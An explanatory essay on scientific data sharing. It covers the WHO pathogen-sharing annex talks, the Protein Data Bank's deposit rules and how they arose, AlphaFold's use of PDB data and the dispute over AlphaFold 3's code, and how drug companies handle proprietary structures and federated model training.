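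Brazil's experience supports his point about leverage. During the 2016 Zika outbreak, its laws on genetic resources held up the export of samples, according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*. Then the virus reached Puerto Rico, and American researchers no longer needed Brazil's permission. If a virus has spread to five countries and each independently has a 70% chance of holding out for better terms, the chance that all five do is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Indonesia's position in 2006 was unusually strong because it had so many of the cases.

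Love's alternative, though, would shift leverage from the suppliers to governments. The governments whose approval and orders matter most to a vaccine company are mainly those of rich countries, which want the first doses for themselves in a pandemic. The duty would help suppliers only to the extent that these governments were willing to enforce it at that point. A contract signed in advance partly shares this weakness, but it would at least give the suppliers something in writing.

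Flu may end up outside the new system. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a draft note on leaving influenza viruses out of the system's definition of pathogens, which would keep the 2011 bargain separate. The September talks ended without consensus. In November, the French ambassador Anne-Claire Amprou joined the leadership of the negotiations (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). On 13 November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the target for finalizing the annex.

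## Protein structures: the Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold

Since the 1990s, journals have required biologists who work out a protein's structure to deposit it in the Protein Data Bank as a condition of publication. The biologists get nothing extra for sharing, whereas the pandemic talks are stuck on what countries should get in return for sharing viruses. The deposited structures allowed Google DeepMind to build AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

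### What the bank holds and who pays

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. A protein's structure is a list of the positions of its atoms. Biologists usually find these positions by growing the protein into a crystal and firing X-rays at it, or by freezing it and taking pictures with an electron microscope. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures and passed 250,000 in February 2026.

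Berman and Burley (2025) estimate in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that redoing the experiments behind the 214,070 structures the bank held in 2023 would cost about $21 billion, or $98,000 each. Checking and archiving a new structure costs about $420, and keeping it costs about $10 a year. Berman and Burley both work for the bank's American partner, RCSB PDB, so they have an interest in a large replacement figure, but even a tenth of it would far exceed the cost of archiving and keeping the structures.

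Governments and charities pay for nearly all of this. American agencies have supported the bank since it opened, and European, Japanese and Chinese funders support its partner sites. The American site's grants for collecting, storing and distributing the data came to about $7.5 million in 2023. Berman and Burley's list of funders includes no AI company. Anyone may download the whole archive and use it for any purpose. Structural biologists made up almost all the users in 1971 but now probably make up less than 1%.

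Unlike the Protein Data Bank, the Cambridge Structural Database, which holds smaller molecules, lost its public funding and now relies on subscriptions. According to *Crystallography in Open Science and its open educational resources*, people can download single structures for free but not the full collection of 1.4 million.

### From a petition to a rule

Deposit was voluntary at first, and the head of the bank wrote to crystallographers to tell them about it. In the 1980s some crystallographers decided that this was not enough. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) describes how Richard Dickerson lobbied journals and Fred Richards collected almost 200 signatures for a petition to make deposit a condition of publication. The International Union of Crystallography published guidelines in 1989. The US National Institutes of Health based its grant rules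 on them, and journals followed over the next decade. *Nature* did so in January 1996, though its editors kept the right to make exceptions (IUCr, *Coordinating Nature*, 2019).

The guidelines contained a compromise. Authors could hide the atomic positions for up to a year after their paper appeared, and the underlying measurements for up to four. By 1998 a biologist could often solve a structure in less time than the permitted delay, and Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues (1998), in *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*, proposed ending the delay after publication. Journals agreed. Sussman (1998), in *Protein Data Bank Deposits*, reported that requests for a one-year hold fell from more than 75% of new entries to under 22% within a year. (The proposal, which Sussman also signed, had put the earlier share at nearly half, so the fall may have been less dramatic.)

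The wwPDB (2025), the international consortium that runs the bank, now lets biologists keep a structure hidden until publication or for one year after deposit, whichever is shorter. A preprint counts as publication. When the year is up, they must release the structure or withdraw it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten laboratories each have a new structure. Publishing a paper is worth 10 to a laboratory, releasing the data reduces that by 3 because the laboratory loses some of its head start, and each released structure is worth 1 to each of the other nine laboratories. If journals do not require the data, each laboratory is better off by 3 if it withholds them, whatever the others do. All ten therefore withhold their data, and each ends up with 10. If journals require the data, a laboratory must release them to publish, so all ten do. Each then gets 7 from its own paper and 9 from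 the others' structures, for a total of 16.

Hardin called this kind of arrangement "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon," and here the people under the rule had asked for it. Journals could enforce the rule because every academic biologist wanted to publish in them, but it doesn't bind anyone who doesn't need to publish. The genome scientists who met at Fort Lauderdale had no similar means of enforcement and could only ask users to behave well.

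### What DeepMind took and returned

DeepMind's announcement, *Developing an AI solution to 50-year-old protein challenge* (2020), said the company had trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the bank. The number was probably smaller. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, the 2021 paper describing the system, says the team used only structures released by 30 April 2018. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* and later yearly counts imply that the bank held roughly 140,000 structures at that date. It held close to 170,000 when DeepMind made the announcement. At Berman and Burley's average cost per structure, replacing 140,000 would cost about $14 billion. The main training run took about eleven days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores.

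The team got more out of the data by also training AlphaFold on its own predictions. A first version predicted structures for about 356,000 proteins, and the team kept the confident predictions. A second version drew three-quarters of its training examples from these and one quarter from the Protein Data Bank, and it was more accurate. This is the opposite of model collapse, in which models get worse by training on model output, but the team filtered the predictions and kept real measurements in the training data.

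DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and built a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). The *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million predictions, over 1,800 for every structure in the training data, and allows commercial use with credit. The biologists who had filled the Protein Data Bank were among the first to benefit. They solve more than 90% of new X-ray structures by starting from an earlier structure or a predicted one. AlphaFold 2 is a fair example of contributors to an open resource benefiting from a company's use of it, even though no contract or rule required the company to give anything back.

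AlphaFold's structures are predictions, and AlphaFold 2 was less accurate for proteins with few known relatives and for those that take their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. The Protein Data Bank has refused purely computed structures since 2006, long before AlphaFold, so predicted and experimental structures stay in separate databases. Developers who collect text from the web have no such separation between human and machine writing. Some errors could still pass from a prediction into an experimental structure that starts from it, but depositors must also submit their measurements, so others can check the structure against them.

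### AlphaFold 3 and the missing code

AlphaFold 3, which *Nature* published in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* states that all the scientific data behind it came from public sources, including a January 2023 copy of the Protein Data Bank, which then held about 200,000 structures. But DeepMind did not release the code, and instead offered a web server for non-commercial use. The server had a daily limit and a short list of permitted small molecules, so outsiders could not test how a new drug might bind. Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, had no such limits.

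Roland Dunbrack of Fox Chase Cancer Center reviewed the AlphaFold 3 paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code but did not get it, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability for Google DeepMind* (2024). He and nine colleagues protested in a letter that the paper was not "usable, scalable, and transparent". The letter had more than 1,000 signatures by 28 May, according to an opinion piece in Undark. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist in San Francisco, said in GEN's *AlphaFold 3 Angst* that emails were circulating within an hour of publication because nobody could test or reproduce the claims.

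ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* recounts *Nature*'s reply that publishing private research promotes the sharing of knowledge and that its editors may decide whether authors must release all their code. This defense has some merit, since a company that had to give everything away might publish nothing, and the AlphaFold3 paper did describe the method in enough detail for others to imitate. But the journal had refused for almost thirty years to publish structures without the data, and the company got the prestige of a *Nature* paper on easier terms than the biologists whose data it had used.

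The protest partly worked. DeepMind promised within days to release the model and did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use. The code is of little use without the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and DeepMind gives these only to academics who ask for them, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. Elofsson's *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* notes that the code's licence also requires people who share a modified version to do so on the same terms. The bank attaches no such condition to its structures. If it had, DeepMind might have had to open AlphaFold 3 from the start, but drug companies might also have stopped using the bank.

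Open data limited how long DeepMind could keep its lead. By the time it released AlphaFold 3's code, several companies had built their own versions, including Baidu (HelixFold3) and the American start-up Chai Discovery (Chai-1). The same month, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, with code and weights under a licence that allows commercial use. ByteDance followed with Protenix, and in October 2025 an academic and industry consortium released a preview of OpenFold3. All of these models were trained on the Protein Data Bank, whose 200,000 structures remain available to competitors even when a company keeps its own model private.

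The newest systems are more closed again. Chai Discovery did not release its next model, Chai-2, which designs antibodies. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs presented a drug-design system that more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how small molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins. It published the results but not the code or a full account of the method, so rivals have much less to copy than they had in 2024.

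### Deposits since AlphaFold

The yearly totals of structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank do not suggest that AlphaFold has discouraged biologists from measuring structures. Biologists may have less reason to measure a structure that a machine can predict. Editors may also be less interested in it, much as they are less interested in a result that another team has published first. The totals are from wwPDB's *Statistics For PDB Structures That Are Deposited And Processed By Year*, except the 2025 figure, which is from RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*.

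| Year | New deposits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 8,299 | |
| 2019 | 13,377 | |
| 2020 | 15,436 | Rush of coronavirus research; AlphaFold 2 announced |
| 2021 | 14,573 | AlphaFold 2 code and database released |
| 2022 | 16,344 | |
| 2023 | 17,064 | |
| 2024 | 19,322 | AlphaFold 3 |
| 2025 | 20,974 | |

Annual deposits grew by an average of 4.9% a year in the decade to 2019 and by 7.8% a year from then until 2025. If growth had continued at the earlier rate, there would have been about 17,800 deposits in 2025. There were 5,306 in the first quarter of 2026, slightly ahead of the 2025 pace.

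AlphaFold probably explains only part of the growth in the Protein Data Bank. Releases of X-ray structures stayed at around 10,000 a year from 2019 to 2024, and most of the growth came from better electron microscopes, although AlphaFold's predictions do help biologists interpret the microscope images. Asian laboratories supplied more than half of the increase over the same period. AlphaFold may have discouraged some experiments, and the better microscopes may have hidden the effect, but there was no collapse like Stack Overflow's.

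The totals are weak evidence of willingness to share, because biologists must deposit their structures to publish. Their choice of when to release the structures is better evidence. In 2025 they asked to keep 85.6% of new structures hidden until publication and allowed the immediate release of only 7.5%. The share released immediately was 4.7% in early 2026, though one quarter is too short a period to conclude much from. Without the deposit requirement, the bank would presumably receive far fewer structures.

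Some biologists let a contest called CASP use protein structures they have solved but not yet released. Every two years, its organisers ask developers to predict these structures, and AlphaFold 2 became well known for its results there in 2020. A structure can serve as a blind test only until it becomes public, so these targets get used up, unlike the rest of the Protein Data Bank. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026) reports 1,300 targets over sixteen rounds, about 80 per round, and says that good targets are now harder to find because the contest concentrates on what AI still does badly.

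### What drug companies keep

A drug company usually gains more from a head start on its competitors than from publishing a paper. Its chemists may solve the structure of the same protein dozens of times, each time with a different candidate drug attached, and publishing those structures would show competitors what it is working on. Companies made 899 (4.6%) of the 19,732 deposits that wwPDB sorted by depositor in 2024. Nobody outside the industry knows how many unpublished structures they hold.

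Drug companies use the public structures heavily. Berman and Burley report that the Protein Data Bank had structures for about 88% of the proteins targeted by the 171 small-molecule drugs that American regulators approved between 2010 and 2018. Many companies keep a copy of the whole bank behind their own firewalls, where they can combine it with data they have not shared. This does not damage the bank, but it means that taxpayers have paid for part of a collection that only the company can see.

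The private structures matter more now that AI models predict how drugs bind, because the public bank has relatively few examples of different drug-like molecules bound to the same protein. Several companies have therefore begun to train a shared model without sharing their data with one another. AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson were early members of one such group, and Bristol Myers Squibb, Takeda and Astex joined in 2025. The software company Apheris runs the training, which starts from the OpenFold3 model.

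In federated learning, each company trains a copy of the model on its own structures, behind its own firewall, and sends back only the changes to the model's weights. A central server averages these changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. The changes can reveal something about the data, so the organisers have to add safeguards.

The finished model is a club good because only members get it, and a company that contributes nothing is excluded. But secrecy makes contributions hard to police. The organisers can test whether a company's updates improve the model, but they cannot see the structures it left out. If five companies each add 3 to the model's value for every member, each gains 15. A company that holds back its best structures and contributes mediocre ones worth 1 still gains 13, and keeps its most valuable data from four competitors.

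Journals got academics to share structures because academics needed to publish. Drug companies need regulators' approval, so a regulator could require a company to deposit the structures of a drug and its target once the drug is on the market. By then the patent protects the drug, and secrecy about the molecule matters less. Structures of failed candidates would be harder to get, though competitors and AI developers would most like to see those.
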